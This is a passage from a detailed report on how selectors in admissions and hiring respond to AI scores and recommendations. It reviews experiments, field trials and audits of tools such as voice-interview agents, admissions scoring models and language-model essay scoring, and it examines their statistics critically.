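If written explanations persuade people too well, a tool could show a number instead. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version of the researchers' paper presented this as a paradox of persuasion. In a revised version from August 2026, the differences in catching mistakes across four kinds of support narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

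A confidence figure also means little unless someone can check how often the tool's answers are correct when it reports 80% confidence. A developer can do this for facts, such as whether a certificate is genuine, by comparing the tool's answers with the records. For ratings of compassion, the developer could at best measure how often trained raters agreed with the tool.

Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers propose showing selectors reasons both to accept and to reject an applicant. This would at least stop the software from presenting only one side, and it suits applicants who are strong in some ways and weak in others. The researchers didn't test it in their experiment. It could also mislead selectors, because a language model can write an equally fluent case against an outstanding applicant, and a selector who sees two paragraphs of equal length might assume the decision is close.

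### Judging before seeing the score

Some MIT Solve screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues see this as a way to protect independent judgement, but warn that it could take more time and effort.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice. They gave 199 people a simulated AI to help them cut carbohydrates from meals, and some of its advice was wrong. One design asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, another made people wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only on request. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. An employer that chooses software by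 asking selectors what they like could easily pick the version that protects least against wrong advice.

Planning meals is a long way from choosing nurses, and the experiment was short. But judging first has an advantage that doesn't depend on any experiment, which is that it leaves a record of how far the advice moved each selector. If a selector first rates an applicant 4, sees the tool's 8 and settles on 5, she has moved a quarter of the way:

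(final rating − first rating) / (tool's rating − first rating) = (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25

In the earlier example where the tool's score should get 2.2 times the weight of the selector's rating, she should on average move her rating about 69% of the way to the tool's score (2.2 / 3.2), with both on the same scale. A university can measure this only if selectors rate each applicant before they see the score. A hurried selector may type 5 for everyone to get to the score, which would make the measurement unreliable, so the university should check how much the first ratings vary.

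Showing advice only on request may protect people less than the meal experiment suggests. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions and could always decline to answer. When AI advice was available, they almost never declined, whether they had to ask for it or saw it automatically. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was wrong, and people with access to it were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but people still declined far less often than without AI.

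Because the advice was always wrong, the accuracy figures are weak evidence about a tool that is usually right. The effect on declining to answer matters more for values-based selection, where "I can't tell" is often the correct answer. An interviewer who has heard nothing relevant to integrity should leave that mark blank. If the software has already put a 6 in the box, she may not notice that she has no evidence of her own. A form could ask whether she has enough evidence before showing her a suggested mark.

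Designers could also build prompts into the software that challenge the selector's reasoning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasons, and "defeaters", which give them grounds to doubt a conclusion. They argue for both on philosophical grounds and report no trial. In practice, people may avoid the extra information. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes research by Alex Chan on why people turn away from explanations of AI decisions. By the fiftieth file, selectors will probably be ignoring any prompt they can dismiss with one click.

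### Letting selectors adjust the advice

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting selectors adjust a tool's recommendations could therefore reduce algorithm aversion. A selector who makes small changes to a good tool's recommendations may do better than one who ignores them.

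In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation as it stood, while others could adjust it. People chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised that preference by 7 percentage points.

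Sele and Chugunova found that participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Human involvement therefore made the decisions less accurate, even though it made the algorithm more popular. This result would be expected if participants knew too little to tell a bad prediction from a good one. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance between accuracy and popularity to vary with the algorithm's reliability, the expertise of the person monitoring it, and whether that person can see and understand the information behind a recommendation.

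Employers have the most control over the last condition. A selector who sees only a compassion score of 6 has no better basis for adjusting it than these participants probably had. If the selector can also read the applicant's statement, they might notice that the software missed a paragraph.

What selectors can adjust also matters. A panel could change the weights before the round, after seeing how the new weights would reorder last year's applications, instead of changing individual scores during it. This may give selectors some of the same sense of control without leading to hundreds of small corrections. A trial would have to test whether it makes them as willing to use the tool, since participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment adjusted individual recommendations rather than weights.

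### Requiring reasons or approval for overrides

Many employers would rather control overrides than encourage them. They usually require a selector who goes against the tool to write down why. The harm this rule does depends on which overrides it discourages. In the earlier example, a selector's 20 overrides raised the number of correct decisions from 140 to 144 out of 200. Suppose a tedious form stops half of those overrides.

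| Overrides that remain | Right | Wrong | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 (no form) | 12 | 8 | 144 |
| 10, if the form mostly stops hunches | 9 | 1 | 148 |
| 10, if the form stops overrides at random | 6 | 4 | 142 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same rule could help or harm. It helps if selectors with good reasons find the form easy to complete, but harms if their best insights are hard to put into words or if everyone is too busy. Asking for reasons only when selectors disagree also makes agreement the easier option. A fairer rule would require a reason for every decision, or for a random sample of them.

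Even then, the reasons may come from the tool. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four choices between defensible methods, a coin toss decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and they followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

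These experts were doing demanding work and could have given their own reasons. A hospital that reads its selectors' written reasons would probably find them sensible and conclude that oversight was working, even if the software supplied most of the wording. The simplest protection is to collect the reasons before the selector sees the tool's output. The hospital could then compare them with the tool's text.

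If a selector needs a second person's approval to override the tool, the approver should first read the application without knowing who recommended what. Otherwise, the tool's recommendation counts as a vote against the selector from the start. A strict approval rule may also leave selectors feeling that the decision isn't theirs, which defeats one purpose of having a person decide. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an advice article for personnel managers, recommends keeping a log of disagreements with AI and protecting the staff who disagree. A log with almost no entries might mean that the tool is excellent, or that junior staff don't dare to contradict it.

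An employer might let only experienced selectors override the tool, and some medical evidence favours this. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which people without training deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its mistakes. At MIT Solve, however, experience did not protect reviewers against rationales for rejecting projects on matters of opinion. A likely reason is that dermatologists learn from biopsies whether they were right, but someone who has judged applicants' values for 20 years may never have learned how the rejected ones would have done. Years of service are therefore a doubtful basis for deciding who may override a values score, and a record of correct overrides on checkable facts would be a better one.

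### Hiding the score on clear cases

A tool could withhold its score for applicants whom any competent reader would pass or fail, and show it only for the rest. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this idea. It describes an MIT model that identifies when an AI assistant is likely to raise a team's accuracy and when it will lower it. So far, the case for hiding scores in selection rests more on reasoning than on trials.

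Hiding the score on clear cases probably improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose 200 of 300 applicants are clear cases, and selectors get 98% of them right alone but 97% with the tool, because seeing the score occasionally leads them to abandon the obvious answer. On the other 100, they get 65% right alone and 75% with the tool. Always showing the score gives 194 + 75 = 269 correct decisions, and hiding it on the clear cases gives 196 + 75 = 271. The stronger reason to hide it is that selectors stay in practice and the university keeps collecting judgements that the tool hasn't influenced.

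Hiding scores does not reduce bias near the cut-off, where Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that a biased tool has the most influence. Another problem is that a selector who opens a slightly weak application and finds no score may infer that the software rated it very low. To prevent this, the university could also hide the score on a random share of the close cases, so that a missing score no longer indicates how the tool rated the application.

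## Randomised trials inside real admissions and hiring

A few research teams have randomised what selectors see, or who interviews the applicants, in real admissions and hiring rounds. None of these trials measured compassion or integrity, but they show how selectors respond to a tool when places and jobs are at stake.

### Two scores for the same applicant

During the pandemic, a highly selective American university stopped requiring standardised test scores. Its scoring tool had relied heavily on them, and applications were rising. Hansol Lee, AJ Alvero, René Kizilcec and Thorsten Joachims worked with the admissions office on a replacement. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, they describe testing its influence on 19,545 applications in the 2022 round.

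The new software learned from earlier rounds to predict whether the university would admit someone. It used school grades, essays, activities and personal details, but not recommendation letters, which only the admissions officers could read. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each file. They could use it to decide which files to open first, or to look again at someone they might have overlooked, but the software did not admit or reject anyone automatically.

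Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much the number itself mattered. They define **algorithmic sensitivity** as how much the chance of a favourable decision changes when selectors see a higher instead of a lower score for the same applicant:

AS = E[Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)]

Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over applicants. If officers would admit 6% of a group when shown the higher scores and 4% when shown the lower ones, the sensitivity is 2 percentage points. Calculating this doesn't require knowing who deserved a place, which makes the measure useful for judgements of values.

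The university decides on each applicant only once, so Lee and colleagues had to compare groups. It would have been wrong to raise or lower scores at random, because that would mean knowingly giving some real applicants worse scores than they had earned. The researchers therefore built two models, training Model 1 on the 2020–21 round and Model 2 on that round and the one before. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from an earlier round, Model 1 would rank the admitted one higher about 87% of the time and Model 2 about 88%. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants in the trial, and those scores differed by about two steps on average.

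For each applicant, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random with equal probability. They didn't know which model had produced it. Suppose Model 1 gives an applicant a 4 and Model 2 gives her a 7. Randomising the model then also randomises whether officers see her higher or lower score. Across thousands of such applicants, those whose higher score officers saw and those whose lower score they saw should otherwise differ only by chance.

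Neither model was clearly better, so nobody received a score that the researchers knew was worse. Model 2 had done slightly better on past data, but its older records might have been out of date. This defence is stronger for the models overall than for individual applicants. Lee and colleagues accept that an applicant who got the less favourable of her two scores "bore a real consequence of the design".

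### How small the effect could be

The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Among them, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 1.07 points (0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33), so the true effect could be zero.

Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "largely invariant" to which score officers saw. That may be right, but when a university rejects almost everyone, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be a meaningful change in an applicant's chances. The university admitted about 4.0% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. At the top of the interval, 1.07 points, the higher score would make admission about a quarter more likely. Across all 14,305 applicants, the estimate of 0.42 points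 amounts to 60 places and the top of the interval to about 150.

If officers were following the score, a bigger gap between an applicant's two scores should have a bigger effect. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern, but their table of these results reverses the signs for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher. For example, when the gap was three steps, the university admitted 5.31% of those applicants if officers saw Model 1's higher score and 1.57% if they saw Model 2's lower one, but the table lists this 3.74-point rise as a fall. The overall estimate of 0.42 has the right sign. The following table corrects the reversed signs and combines the results for both models.

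| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 (± 1.1) |
| 2 steps | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 (± 1.3) |
| 3 steps | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 (± 1.4) |
| 4 steps | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 (± 2.1) |
| 5 steps | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 (± 2.9) |
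| 6 steps | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 (± 4.1) |

The effect still doesn't grow steadily with the gap, and at five steps it is clearly negative, which is hard to explain except as chance. But among all applicants with a gap of two steps or more, the higher score went with a rise in admissions from 3.1% to 4.2%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points with a margin of error of 0.8. This would be fairly strong evidence if the comparison had been planned in advance, but it wasn't, and dividing up the data in enough ways will turn up something striking. The result is a good reason to repeat the trial, and it makes the claim that officers were unmoved "even when the models disagree substantially" too strong.

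The results for separate groups are also uncertain. None of the estimates for women, international applicants, first-generation students or underrepresented minorities was statistically significant. But for the 1,740 minority applicants whose scores differed, the estimate was 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, so an effect of 4 points is possible.

### Ignoring a score or using it well

Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but this isn't evidence that the scores influenced officers. The software had learned to predict officers' decisions, so its scores would track those decisions even if no officer had seen them. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take the link as a sign that the scores were "consequential inputs".

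Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between two explanations for a sensitivity near zero. The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have sensibly given it little weight because they had already read most of what it summarised. In the earlier calculation, the best weight for a rating that overlapped heavily with a better one was zero, and a score that imitates past officers may overlap heavily with the judgement of present ones. The difference would matter if the university bought a much better model, because officers who ignore scores would gain nothing from it.

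The trial also had no group of applicants without a score, and both models gave an average score of 5.48. If seeing any number made officers read faster, or if both models undervalued the same kind of applicant and officers followed them, decisions would have changed equally in both groups and the comparison would not have shown it. The trial therefore tests the influence of the models' disagreements, but not the influence of any bias they share. Lee and colleagues cite a court trial that had a group without scores, in which Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether judges saw a risk assessment before deciding on pretrial release. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

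### Software interviews and recruiters decide

A tool can also change what selectors know by collecting the information itself. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomised the 67,056 that were eligible. They assigned 13,557 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Some applicants never completed an interview.

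The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, covering up to 14 topics such as work history, career goals and willingness to work shifts. Everyone who finished the interview then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

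| Share of all applicants in the group | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. They count everyone assigned to each group, so the AI's results aren't inflated by leaving out people who refused to talk to it. About 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript ended because the applicant was unwilling to speak to an AI, and another 7% ended because the system failed.

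Jabarian and Henkel describe the last row as a 17% rise in retention. This rise came from the AI interviews leading recruiters to hire more people, since about 82% of those who started were still there a month later in both groups. This is still a good result, because we would expect the extra hires to do worse if recruiters had simply lowered their standards. In a revised version, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel report that the workers' productivity didn't fall either.

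The researchers attribute the gain to more consistent interviews. In the transcripts, half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. But using the AI also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also judged her, while those who reviewed an AI interview had taken no part in it. Some of the gain could come from this separation, which an employer can achieve without software by having one recruiter interview and another decide. A fourth group of applicants, interviewed by one recruiter and judged by another, would have shown how much.

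Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when the AI had done the interview. Among applicants who came in person, a rise of one standard deviation in the interview score was associated with a 9.1-point higher chance of an offer when the recruiter had done the interview, but 4.4 points when the AI had. For the language test, the figure rose from 10.8 points to 13.6. This could be algorithm aversion, or it could be reasonable, because a recruiter who has spoken to someone may know things that a recording doesn't convey.

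The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. Among remote applicants who later started the job, the median time from first interview contact to decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days without it. An employer that automates interviews without giving recruiters time to review them may just move the delay from the interview to the decision.

Recruiters rated these interviews on customer service experience, English, the risk of leaving early and salary expectations. A consistent interviewer could plausibly help assess values too, since probing for motives takes time and a tired interviewer may skip it, but this trial didn't test that. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

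### An AI interview before the human one

PSG's voice agent replaced the recruiter's interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews that came before a human one, on a hiring platform called micro1. The AI spent 30 to 40 minutes questioning each applicant for a technical job, then wrote a report rating their skills. Recruiters used the report to draw up a shortlist. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlist and passed or failed them, without seeing the report or knowing which group they had been in. Two of the four authors have positions at micro1.

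The first experiment included only the 1,108 applicants who had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who saw only the résumé and its automatic score. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5.

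In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior engineering job. The researchers invited 25,536 of them to the AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, of whom 19 passed in the AI group and 12 in the other. The difference in pass rates is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so it could be due to chance.

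Both results favour the AI interview, but the samples were small, at 140 and 70 finalists. Different recruiters worked with and without the report, so differences between the recruiters may explain part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group was also almost three times as large as the other group, which made it easier to find 35 strong people. Aka and colleagues estimate that this alone could have added as much as 4.5 points to the gap.

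The report changed whom recruiters chose. In the first experiment, applicants shortlisted with the report had résumé scores 5.6 points lower (out of 100) than those shortlisted without it, but were much more likely to have good ratings from the AI for every skill. The report helped partly because applicants exaggerate on their résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill for which the AI gave them its lowest rating. An independent developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether applicants had shown a skill. Values are harder to check this way, because an applicant who has never cared for anyone can still describe what caring involves, whereas a few technical questions can expose someone who has never used a programming language.

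Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview in the second experiment completed it. Those 6,403 people spent about 35 minutes each, or roughly 3,700 hours in total, competing for 35 places in the next round. Résumé score, education, experience and the other recorded characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 21% of those who had taken the interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't completed it. Aka and colleagues think finishing the interview mainly shows how actively someone is looking for work. A hospital might welcome a sign of motivation, but a task this long also filters out people with two jobs or a relative to look after, who may be the applicants it wants.

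### Knowledge that isn't in the records

Lee and colleagues' officers could read letters that the software couldn't. Some of the best evidence on whether people use such extra knowledge well comes from advising students who already have a place. In 2016, Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 new students to ordinary advisers or to a programme with specially trained advisers, regular reviews of each student's degree plan and software that flagged students at risk. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%.

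The university randomised the whole package, so the result doesn't show that the software worked. Advisers in the programme had about 150 students each, instead of the university's usual 300 or so. None of the ten other institutions in the trial had significant benefits.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used the advisers' logs to look for signs that the advisers knew things an algorithm would not have known. They paired students who looked nearly identical in the university's records and, in copies of the data, randomly swapped the advisers' actions within each pair. If the advisers had acted only on those records and their actions had had no effect, swapping should not have changed how well the actions predicted grades or re-enrolment. Swapping did change this for five of the 20 kinds of action.

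Those five kinds made up 67% of the advisers' actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds were "plausibly" targeted using outside knowledge. That is an upper limit for those five kinds, because a kind of action can pass the test even if advisers used such knowledge only some of the time. It can also pass for other reasons. For example, students who ask for help with next term's timetable are probably planning to come back anyway, so recommending a timetable would predict re-enrolment even if the advice were useless. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can never show on their own whether advisers used outside knowledge.

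The advisers' notes are more convincing. One adviser chose classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another learned that a student was at college only because of pressure from their father, and looked for courses that might interest them. But the most common reason in the notes was low engagement, such as missing an appointment, which software could easily record. The test also used only what the university knew at enrolment, and the researchers didn't have the software's alerts. The software may therefore have already shown the advisers some of what appears to be their own insight.

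### Comparing live rounds with the laboratory

Odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a fairer comparison between the admissions officers' response and that of Wilson and colleagues' participants. The officers' response otherwise looks tiny, but they were admitting about one applicant in 25, while the participants chose between roughly even options.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals chose the applicant with the much better grade about 55% of the time instead of 50%, which multiplies the odds by 1.22. The same change in odds would raise a 4.0% chance of admission to 4.8%. The upper end of Lee and colleagues' interval is about 5.0%, so the officers may have been just as responsive as those professionals. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, moderate bias raised the share of rounds favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs from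 49% to 75%. An equivalent change in odds would raise 4.0% to about 11%, which the trial clearly rules out. At MIT Solve, recommendations alone raised agreement with the AI from 54% to 73%. That change in odds would raise 4.0% to about 9%, which the trial also rules out.

Whether a study was run in a laboratory or in live selection therefore doesn't fully explain how strongly selectors responded. Weak responses appeared in both settings, and the recruiters in Aka and colleagues' live trial responded strongly. One explanation that fits most of these studies is that selectors follow a tool when it provides new information or saves them substantial work, and largely disregard it when it only rates information they already have. This explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so it is a hypothesis for a future trial to test.

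Lee and colleagues suggest four features that might have protected their officers from being swayed: expertise, detailed files, a coarse score and the lack of a threshold. Neither their trial nor the other live trials varied any of these features, so all four remain conjecture, though other evidence makes some more plausible than others.

**Expertise** has the weakest support, given how little it protected reviewers at MIT Solve.

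**Rich files** are a more plausible explanation. An officer who has read two essays and three letters has her own reasons to admit someone, and the Georgia State notes show how much people can learn outside the records. In principle, this would be simple to test by showing the same score beside a full file and a short one.

A coarse score might have seemed too vague to act on. The Joint Research Centre's tool also used a few broad grades and had little influence, but nobody has compared coarse and precise scores in a real selection round.

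The absence of a threshold may matter less than it seems, because selectors can create one themselves. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, recruiters were free to shortlist any of the 25,536 applicants in the AI group, including those who had skipped the interview. The platform labelled 287 applicants "pass", and the recruiters concentrated on them because they had 35 places to fill and couldn't have read every file.

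## Records and audits of tools in use

Organisations that already use these tools have records of what the software recommended and what selectors did next. The records can cover far more decisions than a trial, and they show selectors doing their ordinary work. But nobody assigned the tool at random, so a difference between two sets of decisions may come from something other than the tool, such as the kind of job.

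### Managers who overrode a job test

Meehl wanted to count how often experts were right when they overruled a rule. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) came close to doing this with personnel records from 15 firms. The firms were all filling the same low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests or working in a call centre. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. Software then rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use these ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

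The test contained useful information. The firms introduced it at different sites at different times. After adjustment for site, date and other differences, people hired with its help stayed about 26% longer than people hired without it. Longer stays matter in this job because half the people who left did so within 99 days, and several weeks of that time were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers, who made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants after testing began. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and not the one with the better colour. A manager's exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose 10 greens and 10 yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Pairing each hired yellow with the seven unhired greens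 gives 2 × 7 = 14 exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have given the maximum, 5 × 10 = 50, so her rate is 28%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's results hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), the people she hired stayed about 6% less time, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same site who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not, those who made more of them should have hired better staff. The test also lengthened stays less where managers overrode it more. The increase was about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but only 9% at sites one standard deviation above the average.

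The records show hires but not job offers, so some hires could be wrongly counted as exceptions. A manager who hired a yellow-rated applicant only after every green-rated applicant had turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many green-rated applicants as hires, where such errors are less likely.

Another possibility is that some managers happened to face unusually weak greens. Some of the applicants they passed over got a job there in a later month, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare them with the people chosen first. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Most passed-over applicants never got a job there, so nobody knows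 how long they would have stayed.

The more serious objection is that managers may have wanted something other than long stays, and could reasonably have hired fast workers who would leave early. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as the number of calls handled, for about a quarter of all hires in the data. Managers with exception rates one standard deviation higher hired people who produced 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for a gain of only about 0.08 units. These managers were therefore probably not trading tenure for speed.

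The managers could still have been giving up longer tenure for something that nobody recorded, such as patience with angry callers. This objection would be stronger in care work. A care home manager might knowingly hire a kind young man who plans to leave for nursing school in a year, and a study of tenure would count that hire as a mistake.

Hoffman and colleagues add that the job was simple and solitary, and that the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Selectors' private knowledge may be more useful in skilled work. The study is good evidence against assuming that overrides help, but a hospital would have to repeat it using the outcomes the hospital cares about.

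### Searching with and without the software's list

Recruiters at Jobindex skipped their tool's list of recommended candidates for 37% of vacancies and searched by hand. For the rest, they looked through the list first and then searched. Kaya and Bogers compared the gender balance of the people contacted for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the share of available women contacted by the share of available men contacted, so a result of 1 means equal chances and 0.8 means a woman was four-fifths as likely as a man to be contacted.

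| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top candidates for each vacancy) | 0.699 |
| Recruiter searching by hand only | 0.813 |
| Recruiter using the list, then searching | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found by hand afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest lists, and part of this conclusion is well supported. For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the software's top candidates and 0.854 among the people recruiters contacted. Recruiters therefore corrected much of the imbalance, even though the search results hid names, photographs and gender.

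The advantage over searching by hand is much less certain, because recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The ratio ranges from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a different mix of vacancies could easily shift the average. The published figures suggest that the mix did differ. If the software's lists had a ratio of 0.699 overall and 0.710 where recruiters used them, the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped them. That gap of 0.03 is most of the 0.041 by which using the list appears to beat searching by hand, and recruiters' choices of candidates can't explain it, because these ratios describe the software's lists before anyone had worked on them.

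Jobindex doesn't know which candidates were hired. About 15% of those contacted replied positively, and the rate was no lower for more balanced lists. In childcare, women supplied 64% of the CVs, but a woman was only 73% as likely as a man to hear from a recruiter. For nurses and midwives, the figure was 87%.

### Scoring passion and resilience at Purdue

Purdue University's summer fellowship uses software to score qualities that are closer to values. For the 2026 programme, an eligibility filter reduced about 3,000 applications to 1,200. A language model, GPT-5.2, then scored each statement of purpose out of 3 on each of six qualities, two each under passion, clarity of purpose and resilience. It had to list positives and negatives for every score and support them with quotations from the statement. The whole batch ran overnight and cost $25. In earlier years, staff spent weeks recruiting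 and training a team of graders and reconciling their marks.

One coordinator reviewed the results in about four hours, starting with the highest totals. Reviewing all 1,200 in that time would allow at most 12 seconds each on average, enough to read about 50 words of statements that ran from 500 to 2,000. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the coordinator could scan the quotations to confirm a score without rereading the whole statement. The coordinator may have spent a minute or two on each of the strongest applicants and almost none on the weakest. That would be a sensible way to fill a shortlist, but it would leave the low scores nearly unchecked.

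The low scores also varied the most between models. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the same statements through two other models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.2 gave a statement 13 or more out of 18, the highest and lowest of the three totals differed by about 2 points or less on average. When it gave less than 10, the average difference was 4 points or more. So people were probably least likely to read the statements whose scores depended most on the choice of model.

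Nobody formally compared the model's scores with human scores. The team adjusted the model's instructions until it matched the coordinator's marks on a few example statements, but agreement on those examples is weak evidence of how well it scored the other 1,190 or so. Aggarwal and colleagues plan to compare its scores with those of a panel of human reviewers.

Even with a good result there, it would be unclear what the scores mean. The programme's earlier rubric asked for "contagious enthusiasm", which the model was poor at scoring. The new one asks for things a reader can observe, such as whether the student has applied for opportunities through a competitive process. This makes the scores easier to check, but they now depend less on how much a student cares and more on what the student has had the chance to do. A student who stacked shelves every summer to pay the rent may be just as passionate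 about engineering but have no competitive applications to list.

### What an audit of 80 decisions can miss

MIT Solve gave its tool more power than Purdue did. The software estimated each project's chance of passing the first screening and marked it pass, fail or "to review", and staff had to decide only on the projects marked "to review". MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that the organisation then audited 80 of the projects the tool had passed or failed, and that staff agreed with 70 of those decisions.

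The disagreement rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, but another 80 projects would have given a somewhat different figure. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a proportion *p* from a sample of *n* is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.125, *n* = 80 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 7% to 22%. Staff might therefore disagree with anywhere from about 70 to more than 200 of every 1,000 decisions the tool makes. This assumes that MIT Solve picked the 80 cases at random, though it doesn't say whether it did. The audit also left out the "to review" group, so the figure covers only the cases where the tool was most confident.

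Most of the disagreements did little harm. In eight of the ten, the tool had passed a project that staff would have failed, and later reviewers could still reject it. In the other two, the tool had failed a project that staff would have passed. On a second look, staff decided that they had been wrong about one of these projects and that the other would not have reached the semi-final anyway.

MIT Solve doesn't say how many rejections the audit covered, so applicants can't tell from the one wrongful rejection it found how common such errors are. If it covered 40, the same formula puts the true rate of wrongful rejection between 0.4% and 13%, or between 4 and about 130 of every 1,000 applicants the software rejected.

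Like a short experiment, an audit of this size can easily miss rare errors. An error that affects 1% of cases has a 45% chance of not appearing among 80. Errors concentrated in a small group are also hard to find. If eight of the 80 applicants wrote in a second language, doubling the disagreement rate for that group would add an average of one disagreement to the audit, which nobody would notice. Auditors who can see the tool's decision may also agree with it too readily, as MIT Solve's experiment suggests.

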